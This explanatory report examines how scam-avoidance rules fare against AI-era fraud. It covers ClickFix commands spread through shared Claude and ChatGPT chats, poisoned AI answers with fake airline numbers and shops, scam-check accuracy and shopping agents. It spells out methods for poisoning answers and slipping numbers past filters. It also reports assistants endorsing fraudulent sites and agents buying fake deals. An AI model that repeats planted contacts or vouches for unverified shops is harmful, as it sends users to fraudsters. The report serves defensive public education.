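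Checking the web address failed because an address shows who runs a website, not who wrote the page. Kaspersky notes that criminals have also put harmful material on Dropbox, Google Docs and Google Forms, but people may find it harder to remember that a stranger can create a page on a chatbot's website. ChatGPT labels shared chats as copies of a conversation with an anonymous user, but someone who has never shared a chat could easily overlook the label or not understand it.

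A Mac specialist who repeated the attack on a virtual Mac for The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* found other clues. Part of the command was unreadable, the password request was worded wrongly, and the password appeared on the screen as the user typed it, which doesn't happen with a genuine request in Terminal. These clues help someone who knows what Terminal normally looks like, but a person opening it for the first time, on the page's instructions, has nothing to compare it with.

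Avoiding advertisements might have helped. Huntress thinks the attackers manipulated Google's search rankings, but The Eclectic Light Company found the ChatGPT link among the sponsored results. The fake browser guide that Kaspersky reported also reached people through an advertisement. The difference matters for prevention because Google can vet its advertisers more easily than it can stop people from gaming its rankings.

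### How common is ClickFix?

ClickFix is an attack that persuades people to paste and run a harmful command themselves. It usually begins with a fake error message or human-verification test that the command is supposed to resolve. Huntress says its case was not ClickFix because there was no such prompt. Kaspersky counts the fake browser guide as a variation of ClickFix, which seems more useful because the harmful step and the defence are the same. Some security companies call the version with installation instructions InstallFix.

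Microsoft (2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025, reported that ClickFix was the most common way in for attackers, at 47% of the attacks in notifications sent by Defender Experts, ahead of phishing at 35%. Defender Experts is a Microsoft service whose analysts look for attacks on customers' systems, so the 47% is not ClickFix's share of all cyberattacks, and it is weak evidence about people at home.

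The same report also has very different figures from Microsoft's incident response team, which organisations call in to deal with a breach. The team attributed 10% of its cases that year to social engineering (manipulating people, as ClickFix does) and 6% to phishing. In another 20%, it did not identify how the attackers got in. One likely reason for the difference is that the notifications include many attacks that defenders caught early, while the response team mostly sees attacks that got further. ClickFix attempts could therefore be very common and still account for a modest share of serious breaches.

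The 47% may also understate how common ClickFix was by the end of the period, because Microsoft dates its rapid rise to November 2024, four months after the period began. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, expected ClickFix to remain a primary way for attackers to gain access to systems throughout 2026. Microsoft's latest annual report still lists it among the main ways attackers exploit people.

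### Shared chats and custom chatbots in 2026

The best data on shared chats come from Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign*, which covers 8 April to 14 June 2026. The attackers bought Google ads aimed mainly at people looking for AI programming tools. The ads first led to fake download pages on GitLab, which hosts code and websites, and from 6 May to shared chats on the real website of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In some of the chats, the attackers posed as Apple Support, and the instructions again ended with a command to paste into Terminal.

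Trend Micro refers to more than 2,000 victims, but its detailed figures count visits, about 2,530 in all, including 626 to shared Claude chats. It does not report how many visitors ran the command.

Visits to the attackers' campaign fell after it moved to Claude's website, from about 68 a day in the four weeks before the switch to about 18 a day in the periods that Trend Micro tracked afterwards. The visit counts don't show why. The attackers may have accepted less traffic because security software was blocking their own pages, or because visitors to a trusted site were more likely to follow the instructions.

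Hackread's *Fake ChatGPT Desktop App Ads Used to Push Password-Stealing Malware* reported that in late May the security company Push Security found ads that led people searching for ChatGPT's desktop app to a shared page on ChatGPT's real website. The page displayed a false notice that the service was down. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), an alert from Azerbaijan's government computer security team, describes the same trick and says the notice directed people to download malware disguised as the desktop app. The rule about avoiding downloads would still have been useful in this case.

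Attackers have also used custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up with a custom name and instructions. *Threat Intelligence Briefing* (Jawa, 2025) described custom GPTs that posed as support assistants for airlines, cryptocurrency exchanges and IT help desks to get personal information and clicks on phishing links. *Hackers Use ChatGPT Custom GPTs in ClickFix Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported that by September 2026 attackers were also using them for ClickFix attacks. These chatbots impersonated legitimate products and got people to run commands on Windows.

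A custom GPT may be more persuasive than a shared chat because it can reply. Someone who hesitates over a command can ask the GPT whether it is safe instead of looking elsewhere for reassurance, and the attacker wrote the instructions that shape the answer.

These methods are still a small part of the problem. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 38 attacks on the company's customers that involved AI in some way, nearly all from the year to June 2026. In 30 of them, attackers impersonated AI software, most often Claude. The typical victim searched for an AI programming tool and landed on a website with a slightly misspelled address, so checking the address would have helped. But Sophos saw attackers move from fake websites to shared ChatGPT conversations across three campaigns against Mac users.

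### What the companies changed

Anthropic banned the accounts behind the Claude chats and disabled the chats after Trend Micro reported them. It also said it was adding measures against abuse of the sharing feature, though Trend Micro does not describe them. Google stopped showing the malicious disk-space ads while The Eclectic Light Company was writing about them. But the ads for Claude chats appeared months later, and Trend Micro counted 33 new Google ad campaigns between 21 May and 14 June. Neither Google nor OpenAI seems to have announced a policy change on ads for shared chats.

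Trend Micro suggests that AI companies look for shared chats that contain commands or download instructions and that people reach through paid ads. This combination would be a much better cue than any the public can use. Many honest programmers share chats that contain commands, so blocking all of these would cause many false alarms. But an honest user has little reason to pay Google to promote a chat about clearing disk space. Checking for both signs would catch the attacks on Claude users and flag almost nothing else, at least until the attackers found another way to bring people to the page.

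Apple made the most direct change by adding a warning to macOS 26.4 and later that appears when someone tries to paste a potentially malicious command into Terminal. The warning is headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked" and mentions chat agents among the places where such instructions appear. Apple also updated the list that macOS uses to recognise malware.

The warning appears just before the harm would happen, and it works the same way whether the instructions came from an email, a website or a chatbot. However, it appears only if Apple recognises the command as dangerous, and people with older versions of macOS don't get it. Attacks on Mac users have continued, and in August 2026 Microsoft described a ClickFix campaign against them that used more than 250 web domains. The sites showed the harmful instructions mainly to visitors who appeared to be using a real Mac and showed others a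 blank or harmless page, which makes the sites harder for security companies to find.

Most of the protections recommended for Windows are aimed at employers. For example, ClickFix attacks often use the Run box, a small window for typing commands, and Recorded Future advises organisations to disable it. Office workers are unlikely to miss it, but people at home rarely have anyone to make that decision for them.

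### "Never paste a command you do not understand"

Security experts mostly want to replace the rule about downloads with one about commands, but they disagree about how strict it should be. Kaspersky advises people not to run any command that a website, message or chat asks them to run. The Eclectic Light Company allows commands from a reputable source that explains them fully, if the reader understands exactly what they do. Microsoft wants employers to teach staff that no legitimate download or verification step requires pasting a command into Terminal.

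Microsoft's advice about verification is right, because nobody needs Terminal to prove that they are human. Closing every page that asks for this is one of the few rules that stop nearly all attacks of this kind and almost never block a legitimate page.

The advice is wrong for downloads. Programmers regularly install software by typing or pasting commands, and Trend Micro recommends official package managers, which usually run by command, as a safer alternative to following instructions on a web page. AI assistants also suggest commands when people ask for computer help. Push Security's researchers argue that AI tools have made it normal to install software by command, even for people who lack the experience to tell a good command from a bad one.

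Even professional monitoring has trouble telling attacks from legitimate software. Sophos reviewed 86 cases that its staff had tagged as involving AI and found that 34 were real attacks and 25 were legitimate AI programming tools that had triggered alerts by behaving suspiciously.

How well the rule works depends on who follows it. Suppose a programmer sees 1,000 commands in a year and does not fully understand 300 of them, one of which is malicious. The rule flags all 300, so 299 of its warnings are false alarms, and the programmer will probably stop following it. Now suppose that 1,000 people who have never used Terminal each find a page that tells them to paste a command, and that 200 of the pages are malicious. None of these people understands the command, so the rule flags all 1,000 pages, and 20% of its warnings are correct. The other 800 people also lose little by following the rule,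 because they can free up disk space through the Mac's own settings.

Another weakness of the rule is that people may think they understand a command when they have only read the attacker's description of it. The shared chat that The Eclectic Light Company tested included an explanation of what its command supposedly did, so a reader who found that explanation clear could have believed they were obeying the rule. Experience does not always help. Trend Micro thinks the attackers targeted people looking for programming tools because such people are used to commands and less likely to be suspicious.

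Looking for unreadable text is easier, and Trend Micro advises people to be especially suspicious of such text. This check would have exposed the command in the Huntress case. But attackers can change what a command looks like, as they did with spelling, and a readable command can still fetch a harmful program. Many honest installation commands also fetch programs, and reading the command does not show what the program will do.

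Kaspersky suggests checking a command before running it, by asking someone knowledgeable or by pasting it into a chatbot and asking what it does and whether it is dangerous. When Kaspersky gave ChatGPT the instructions from the fake browser guide, it warned against following them, although another ChatGPT conversation had supplied them. People should ask in a new chat that they start themselves, since the attacker may control the existing one. The assistant in a new chat can still repeat false information planted on the web, but the attacker no longer writes the whole conversation.

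For most people, the best rule is therefore Kaspersky's strict version, which is to close any page, or any chat they did not start, that tells them to open Terminal or the Run box. Programmers can't do their jobs under that rule, so they depend more on getting software from its official source and on warnings like Apple's.

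## "Look up the official contact yourself": AI answers with false numbers, web addresses and shops

The usual advice for dealing with a suspicious message is to look up the organisation yourself, but this fails if fraudsters have put false details where people look. They did this with search engines long ago, and have since learned to get their own phone numbers, login pages and shops into AI answers.

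### Marcia Hannon's call to Swiss

*Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes the experience of Marcia Hannon, who was arranging a trip from Boston to Geneva for six travellers in their seventies and eighties. Swiss International Air Lines changed one of the flights, which left the group too little time to change planes in Zurich. Hannon first called the number on the tickets, but the line was dead. She then tried the chat on the airline's website, where 47 people were ahead of her. After more than an hour her place had not changed, so she searched Google and dialled the number it displayed.

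A man answered immediately and offered to change the tickets and refund the old ones. Hannon soon received an email with the Swiss logo and a credit card authorisation form. Moments after she approved the charge, American Express notified her that WHOP, an online marketplace unrelated to the airline, had billed her card $4,500. She hung up and reported the fraud. American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious and blocked it, even though she had signed for it.

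Couch-Friedman, who takes up travellers' complaints for the website The Points Guy, says only that Google displayed the number, so it may have come from an AI answer or an ordinary search result. But Couch-Friedman also reports that Google's AI Overview (the AI answer above the search results) and its chatbot-like AI Mode both present scam call centres as the official lines of major travel companies. Other travellers have lost thousands of dollars after calling a false number from Google, and banks and card companies have become less willing to refund them.

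Hannon took reasonable care, trying the two official contacts she had and searching only when both failed. An unexpected call is the usual warning sign of phone fraud, but she made this call herself. Someone who has waited an hour in the airline's queue is more likely to be relieved by an instant answer than to find it odd.

### How a false number gets into an answer

Answer poisoning works through ordinary web pages, so the fraudster does not need to break into the AI company's systems or hide instructions like those in the Gemini email trick. Bullock, in *SEO Poisoning*, a post for the security company ZeroFox, describes a method that other researchers have also documented:

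1. The fraudster writes a document that looks like a helpful answer to a question, such as how to speak to someone at a particular airline. It gives the number of the fraudster's own call centre.
2. The fraudster puts the document, often as a PDF, on the websites of universities and government bodies. Some of these sites let outsiders upload files, and fraudsters break into others.
3. The fraudster repeats the number on sites where anyone can post, such as Goodreads, a site for book reviews, and publishes long lists of links so that search engines find the pages.
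4. Someone asks an assistant for the airline's number. The search returns the planted pages, and the model copies the number into its answer.

ZeroFox found dozens of these PDFs, including some on the websites of Columbia University's business school and Pennsylvania's gambling regulator. One number appeared in several places, and both Gemini and Google then gave it as a genuine contact.

The method suits the way assistants work because a planted page repeats the customer's question almost word for word and puts the number right after it. A company's own page may be headed "Contact us" and hide the number behind a menu. The university's web address also makes the planted page seem reliable, but, as with shared chats, the address shows who runs the website, not who wrote the page.

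### Emirates, British Airways and the study of 374 brands

In December 2025, the security company Aurascape reported that an AI assistant had given a scam call centre's number when asked for the "official Emirates Airlines reservations number". The assistant gave the same number when asked about booking with British Airways, and described it as commonly used. Google's AI Overview gave several false numbers for Emirates, along with step-by-step booking instructions.

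According to Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*, the AI Overview cited ten sources for its answer, some of which appeared to be government and university websites. Ten sources provide more confirmation than one only if different people wrote them independently, rather than one group planting them all.

Aurascape believed this was the first real campaign of its kind, but ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025) had described much the same thing in July. Aurascape's more original finding is that assistants sometimes gave the correct number while also drawing on pages that contained scam numbers. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the assistant will answer the same question correctly later.

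In September 2026, three Israeli researchers published a study of a similar campaign, which they call Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported that their detection system had found active attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo. The researchers documented cases of assistants repeating the false numbers, but the count of targeted brands does not measure how often this happened.

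The attackers put emojis and unusual characters into the phone numbers, which gets the numbers past filters but leaves them readable to AI systems. They publish thousands of new posts a day, and after someone removes a post, AI assistants can still draw on copies in web archives.

The call centres are subtler than the one Hannon reached. Staff sound professional and offer to do what the customer wants, but charge far more than the official price. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), an Israeli news report in Russian, adds that some ask for card details. Travellers who pay too much for a real ticket change may never learn that the call centre wasn't the airline's, so reported losses probably understate the problem.

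### What the companies replied

The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Most of the impersonated companies the researchers contacted replied that the problem was not theirs to solve because nobody had breached their systems.

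Google can reasonably exclude false statements from a programme that pays for software flaws, and its reply doesn't show that it ignores them elsewhere. But fraudsters plant the pages on other people's websites and impersonate companies whose own systems haven't been breached, so if Google and OpenAI also turn reports away, nobody is responsible for the whole problem.

OpenAI's reason is weaker, because an answer that varies can still do a lot of harm. If an assistant gives a false number in 2% of its answers to a question, someone who asks ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it. But if 100,000 customers ask once each, about 2,000 of them will get the false number. To investigate a report of the false number, a company would have to ask the question hundreds of times and measure how often it appears.

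### How often are the phone numbers wrong?

For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive put 178 questions, such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?", to seven AI services. The answers included a phone number 91% of the time, and 64% of those numbers matched the customer service page of the company in question. The title counts the 36% that didn't match as incorrect.

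But a number can be missing from that page and still be genuine. The agency gives the example of the hotel group IHG, which has several numbers that may all reach it. The agency did not measure the share of numbers that lead to fraudsters, but it is probably far below 36%. Its figures for individual services also don't fit the total. It puts the least accurate service, ChatGPT, at 68%, but the average of all seven services cannot be lower than that, so these figures must measure something else.

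When the services cited a source, the number was on the cited page 93% of the time, so the models were mostly copying numbers rather than inventing them. If the two percentages cover the same answers, at least four in five of the numbers that did not match the company's page did match the cited one. Opening the source would have seemed to confirm these numbers, so checking an AI answer's sources gives people only limited protection. About 59% of the citations were to third parties such as GetHuman, a directory of customer service numbers.

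False numbers don't always involve a fraudster. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages in three months from customers of pharmacies and shops because the two chatbots had given out his private number.

There is little good evidence on how many people get false numbers. Virgin Media O2, a British phone and broadband company, announced in April 2026 that 13% of Britons had been shown a fake customer service number "via search engines or AI tools". The company blamed AI tools, but the 13% also includes ordinary searches. Another 22% were not sure whether a number they had found online was genuine, and some people who called a fake number must have believed it was real. ISPreview (2026) pointed out that the company gave no details of how it did the survey. The company has dealt with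 customers who lost money by calling fake numbers, so the problem is real in Britain too.

### Web addresses: from invented to malicious

People also ask assistants where to log in. In July 2025, the security company Netcraft tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models with simple questions such as "I lost my bookmark. Can you tell me the website to login to [brand]?" Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the models gave 131 different hostnames for 50 brands, and that "34% of them were not controlled by the brands at all". A hostname is a site's full name, including any prefix such as "login", and several hostnames can share one domain.

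The 34% refers to the 97 domains behind those hostnames. The right brand owned 64 of them, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated, legitimate businesses. So none of the 97 was a working phishing site, but a fraudster could register one of the unused addresses and wait for assistants to send people there.

Netcraft also wrote that the model gave the correct address two thirds of the time, which doesn't follow because it counted each domain once, however often the models gave it. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times, giving the bank's real address 96 times and a different wrong address the other four times. Four of the five distinct addresses, or 80%, are wrong, but only 4% of the people asking would get a wrong one. The share of users who got a wrong address in Netcraft's test could therefore have been far below a third.

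In the newer test, in June 2026, Netcraft counted answers and looked for real attacks. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports that the company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search engine, about the login pages of large banks and retailers. It got 2,905 answers with 20,706 links. About 1.7% of the answers (roughly 49) contained a malicious link, and 0.28% of the links (roughly 58) were malicious. Perplexity gave the most.

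The 34% covered mostly dead addresses that models had made up, while the 1.7% covers live pages that attackers control and that assistants found by searching the web, so the fall does not mean that assistants became twenty times safer. In one case, the first link in Copilot's answer led to a fake Wells Fargo login page whose address misspelled the bank's name as "wellfargoss". Careful users could have caught the misspelling, but they would have had more trouble with an earlier case, in which Perplexity recommended a fake Wells Fargo page hosted on Google Sites, a real Google service where anyone can publish a page.

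Whether 1.7% is a lot depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Suppose 1,000 people each get a text message that seems to come from their bank, and 250 of the messages are fraudulent. If everyone follows the link, 250 people end up on a fake page. If everyone asks an assistant how to log in instead, about 17 of the answers contain a malicious link among an average of about seven links, so fewer than 17 people would probably click on one. Looking up the bank through an assistant is therefore far safer than trusting the message. But someone who has received no message and wants to check their balance gains nothing from asking, and takes a risk that a saved bookmark would avoid and a password manager would reduce.

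### Shops

Shoppers often have no bookmark or password for a shop, and may never have heard of it. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about online shops, alternative sellers and regional websites for 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of the results.

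Risky sites appeared in about 9% of the 6,795 answers. Perplexity had the highest rate at 15%, followed by ChatGPT at 8% and Gemini at 4%. "Risky" covers shops that impersonate a brand and sellers of suspected counterfeits, but also abandoned domains, which are harmless until a fraudster takes them over. Podqi counted every mention of such a site, even when the chatbot warned against it.

Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that, across all the chatbots, 57% of the answers with a risky site recommended shopping there, 34% mentioned it without comment, and only 9% warned the shopper away. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers with a risky site. The table applies these rates to 1,000 ChatGPT answers, of which 80 would include a risky site. The last column uses ChatGPT's warning rate and assumes that its other answers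 split between recommendations and plain mentions in the same proportion as the pooled ones.

| What the answer does with a risky site | Using the pooled shares | Using ChatGPT's own warning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends it | 46 | about 38 |
| Mentions it without comment | 27 | about 23 |
| Warns against it | 7 | 19 |

So about 4 in 100 of ChatGPT's answers would recommend a risky site. The table also implies that Perplexity and Gemini hardly ever gave warnings. If each chatbot produced about a third of the answers, ChatGPT gave roughly 43 of the 55 or so warnings. That leaves about 12 warnings for the 430 or so risky answers from Perplexity and Gemini, or about 3%.

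The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% in the first round of testing to 7% in the second, later the same month. The companies may have improved something, or the answers may vary a lot, so the 9% average could soon be out of date. Podqi also wrote the questions itself instead of collecting real ones, and it does not know how many people followed such links or lost money.

How often answers included a risky site depended heavily on the type of question. The share was 16% for questions about international delivery or a brand's regional websites. Some chatbots invented regional shops for brands that have none, and Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy shop and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Answers about well-known brands included risky sites about half as often as those about smaller ones.

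Google and OpenAI responded that they continue to improve accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity cited its high scores in independent tests but admitted that no service is perfectly accurate.

### Brands that no longer have a website

The British scam-checking service Ask Silver found a worse version of the same problem in June 2026. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's shopping results included links to copies of two British retailers' websites, Russell & Bromley (shoes and bags) and Dunelm (home furnishings). The fake shops had plausible addresses, such as "therussellbromleyofficial", and offered discounts of up to 80%. They took orders, delivered nothing and stole buyers' payment details.

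Russell & Bromley had become insolvent in January 2026, and another retailer, Next, had absorbed it. The brand no longer had its own official website, but people were still looking for one. A shopper who followed the rule could not have found the official site, and the fakes were the closest match.

Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone may have "poisoned" the data ChatGPT relies on. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT searched the web for a shop and found only fakes. According to Gadget Review's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Are Being Hijacked by Scammers*, OpenAI responded by removing the fraudulent sites from its search index. That fixes the cases Ask Silver reported, but a fraudster can copy the shop again at a new address.

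A shortage of genuine pages could explain most of the pattern in these tests. When an assistant searches for a famous brand's main shop, it finds many genuine pages, and a planted page has to compete with them. When it searches for a small brand's German branch or a closed chain's website, there may be hardly any genuine pages to find. In February 2026, a journalist published a page on his own website claiming that he was the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs, and several major search engines repeated the claim. Netcraft notes that this shows how easily one page can mislead them. But probably no other page dealt with the question, so getting an assistant to give a false address for Amazon should be much harder.

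Newer models may be better at noticing that they have too little evidence. In an experiment that ConsumerAffairs (2026) described in September, researchers put an invented company next to five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of the nine AI models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, and two others did so less often or added caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model tested, consistently left the company out and explained that it could not verify it. The experiment did not test whether a model can spot a fake that comes with planted reviews and a copied website.

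### Is an assistant worse than a search engine?

Ordinary search results can be unsafe too. Scammers have planted fake customer service numbers in Google Search for years, according to Gizmodo's article on Aurascape's findings, and the US government's cybersecurity agency lists manipulated search results among the ways criminals spread malware. In the Virgin Media O2 survey, 13% of Britons always assumed that the top search result was official, while 10% relied on phone numbers from AI tools.

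The testers published rates for AI services only. Measuring how much of the risk is new would require putting the same questions to an ordinary search engine and counting the fake shops on the results page. The phishing training studies that had no untrained group for comparison have the same gap. An ordinary search for a brand's regional shops might do as badly as the chatbots did.

AI search could be safer in some respects. Netcraft cites a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, which found that AI search engines filter out 99.78% of traditional attempts to manipulate search results. But text written specifically for AI systems doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers. The doubled rate may still be low, but an assistant that answers millions of questions would still repeat many falsehoods.

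The main disadvantage of an assistant is that it can present a mistake as a recommendation, whereas a page of search results only lists the fake shop. In Podqi's test, most of the answers that included a risky site endorsed it, and in the Stüssy case the chatbot added a guarantee that no search engine would have given. Follow-up questions also tend to produce more explanation of the same wrong answer.

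Most of those who produced these figures sell a remedy. Aurascape sells AI security, ZeroFox and Netcraft find and remove fraudulent pages for companies, Podqi looks for counterfeits, and Seer Interactive sells advice on how to appear in AI answers. This casts little doubt on the individual cases, because the testers give the questions, the answers and often the fake addresses, and OpenAI acted on some of the cases. It matters more for the rates, which depend on what the testers ask and count. More questions about regional shops would have raised Podqi's 9%, and leaving out the abandoned domains would have lowered it.

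### "Confirm it on the official website"

Nearly everyone who has studied false numbers recommends checking a number on the company's official website or in its app. This is good advice when the person already knows the web address, which takes a few seconds to type. For an unfamiliar company it is circular, because the person has to find the official website first, probably with the same assistant or search engine. Virgin Media O2 also mentions the number on the customer's bill, which fraudsters cannot change by planting pages on the web. But companies sometimes let old numbers go dead, as Hannon's tickets show.

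Companies could reduce the risk by keeping their printed numbers working and answering calls to them. They could also put the number in plain text on an easy-to-find page, so that assistants have the genuine number to copy.

Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* quotes Lily Ray, a search engine specialist, who argues that AI Overviews should not appear for questions such as business phone numbers, where a wrong answer can be dangerous and Google has more reliable sources, such as Google Maps. Ray also considers the small notice that "AI can make mistakes" insufficient. The notice appears whether the answer is right or wrong, so, like a ban on all public Wi-Fi, it doesn't help people tell safe cases from dangerous ones.

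Users would lose very little under Ray's proposal, because someone who wants an airline's phone number doesn't need a paragraph about it. They might sometimes get the wrong department. Seer Interactive found that only 27% of the numbers from AI services matched the company's Google business listing, possibly because many listings give a head office. But reaching a head office would waste only a few minutes. The proposal would help shoppers less, because Google can keep a list of airlines' phone numbers much more easily than a list of every honest shop.

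## Letting the assistant judge: scam checks and shopping agents

Someone who doubts a message can paste it into an AI assistant and ask whether it is a scam, as OpenAI teaches in a video lesson, *Using ChatGPT to Spot Scams* (2025). Unlike the older rules, this one doesn't require people to remember any cues. They can get an answer as soon as they have a doubt, at any hour, without being made to feel foolish. The rule could protect more people than any older one if assistants judge well and people listen to them.

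### How many people ask

OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* estimates that people send ChatGPT about 15 million messages a month to check for scams. Even if each message came from a different person, that would be little more than 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. In a poll of 1,034 US adults cited in the article, 36% had used AI to help spot a scam, but only 16% of older adults had. About two thirds of each group said they would probably use a free, simple tool. OpenAI has since begun a multi-year effort with AARP, a US organisation for older people.

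OpenAI estimated in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than others use it for scams. This ratio is weak evidence about the balance of benefit and harm, because a fraudster can send the result of one conversation to thousands of people. OpenAI also found that, for every scam operation it had disrupted since its previous report, ChatGPT had helped someone recognise the scam. This shows that the checks can work, but ChatGPT could still have given many wrong answers.

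There are dedicated services too, such as Ask Silver. ScamAdviser gives websites a trust score, and VirusTotal runs a web address past more than 70 security products. Such link checkers have little information about new scams. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected scam messages posted on the discussion site Reddit and looked up the 31,288 links in them. VirusTotal had never analysed 71% of the links, and only about 10% had been flagged by any of the products. Some of the unflagged links were probably harmless in themselves, such as those that move a conversation to WhatsApp. An assistant, by contrast, can judge the wording of a message that nobody has reported before.

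### How accurate the verdicts are

Lu and Butler also gave four AI models the text of 175,430 scam exchanges and asked whether each looked like a scam, much as an ordinary user would. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 18.8% of them. Meta's Llama 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% and wrongly flagging 0.5% of honest conversations. A model specially trained to detect fraud wrongly flagged 60.2% of honest conversations, too many for it to be useful.

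The 0.5% is probably too low, because the honest conversations were casual chats. A real bank alert looks much more like a scam than a chat about films does. *PiMRef* (2025), a study of phishing detection, used genuine account-security notifications as its honest emails for this reason. But software read the scam messages from screenshots, and its mistakes may have made the models look worse than they are.

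Other tests found more false alarms. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), two commercial models judged 97% and 87% of messages correctly. The weaker one, Gemini, wrongly flagged 351 of 1,426 honest messages (about 25%), and the other flagged 38 (about 3%). Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues tested older models on 2,742 real messages in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026). The best, OpenAI's o1, recognised 92% of the scams but cleared only 58% of the honest messages, calling the rest scams or uncertain.

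The best results come from newer models that could look around a whole website. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 honest ones, and asked six current models whether each was legitimate. The models recognised 97% of the scam sites on average. They wrongly flagged honest sites between 0% and 9% of the time, about 4% on average.

In the earlier example of 1,000 suspicious messages, 250 of them fraudulent, an assistant that caught 97% of the fraudulent messages and wrongly flagged 4% of the legitimate ones would be right in 89% of its warnings, up from 73%. Only 1% of the messages it passed would be fraudulent, down from 7%.

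Real websites are probably harder to judge than the ones in the test. Wu and colleagues made sure every scam site showed a clear sign of the fraud before payment, and they had to add that sign to about half of them. The test also had only 53 honest sites, so a model that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 5%.

### Missing context and messages written to fool the model

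Many messages don't contain enough information for anyone to judge whether they are scams. Experts who labeled messages for Topcuoglu and colleagues could not decide on 29% of them without knowing more, such as the sender's address or where a link led. An assistant should call these messages uncertain, but o1 did so for only 23% of them and gave a firm verdict on the rest.

The models in Lu and Butler's test most often missed scams that begin with a text seemingly meant for someone else. Fake notices about parcels and road tolls were among the easiest for them to recognise. A text like "Are we still on for dinner on Friday?" is not fraudulent in itself, and the request for money may come weeks later. Someone who asks an assistant about the first text and gets a reassuring answer should therefore ask again if the conversation turns to money.

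More context does not always help. When Topcuoglu and colleagues gave GPT-4o ScamAdviser's ratings of the links, the share of scams it recognised fell from 88% to 49%. The model may have treated a link with no bad rating as reassuring, though the researchers did not test this. They also tried a list of common warning signs, such as urgency and poor spelling, which raised the share of honest messages that one small model cleared from 3% to 42% but made almost no difference to o1. The larger models had presumably already learned these rules of thumb.

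What the user asks also matters. F-Secure's *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam* describes how someone at the security company asked ChatGPT about a sweater from an advertisement, without asking whether the shop was honest. ChatGPT found the shop, which was a scam, and reported that the sweater cost $59.99 instead of $199 in a retirement sale and that only six were left. It mentioned some bad reviews and suggested paying by credit card, but otherwise repeated the scammer's claims.

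Fraudsters can also write messages to get around the assistant's check. GPT-5's commercial service refused to judge 6,149 of Lu and Butler's scam messages, about 3.5%, because of "inappropriate content" such as swearing, so a fraudster could block some checks by adding a few swear words. Fraudsters might also use prompt injection when people give the assistant a whole email or web page.

Training a model on known scams may not help for long, because fraudsters change their stories. Topcuoglu and colleagues trained a small model on part of their collection, and it classified 59% of a test sample correctly, about as well as the large general models. On a security company's collection of almost 60,000 other messages, its accuracy fell to 39%, while that of the large model Llama 3.1 70B stayed at about 60%.

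### Do people follow the verdict?

A correct scam verdict protects people only if they act on it. There is little direct evidence on how the public treats these verdicts, but *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measured how people use AI advice when answering ordinary questions. They accepted wrong advice in about 35% of cases and rejected correct advice in about 41%. People who regularly used AI to check facts were no better at telling good advice from bad.

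If people treated scam verdicts the same way, they would ignore about 99 of the assistant's roughly 243 correct warnings about the 250 frauds in the example. Those ignored warnings would matter much more than the seven or so frauds the assistant missed. People probably do take scam warnings more seriously, since they were already worried when they asked. But someone who has spent months talking to a supposed romantic partner may not want to believe the answer.

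Users also don't know how far to trust an assistant. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), Microsoft tested how analysts handle reported emails with an AI's help, and deliberately included a few wrong verdicts. Microsoft told one group that about 80% of the AI's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Ordinary users get no such figures, which would vary by type of scam.

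A cautious user treats a scam check's warning as a reason to stop and its all-clear as weak evidence of safety, because a false warning usually wastes a few minutes, while a false all-clear can lead someone to lose their savings.

### Shopping agents

A shopping agent has to judge websites without being asked to. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026), who writes the No Hacks column for the trade site Search Engine Journal, tested nine AI models on Christmas shopping in 6,156 runs. The models bought what Manic calls an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, and Claude Opus was the only one that never did. If each model did the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

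Thousands of runs give a precise estimate of how often agents bought the fake deal in the test, but a less obvious fake or a different instruction could produce a very different rate. The most informative result is that one model never bought it, so shopping agents don't inevitably fall for such deals. For now, the choice of agent may protect a user more than anything the user does later.

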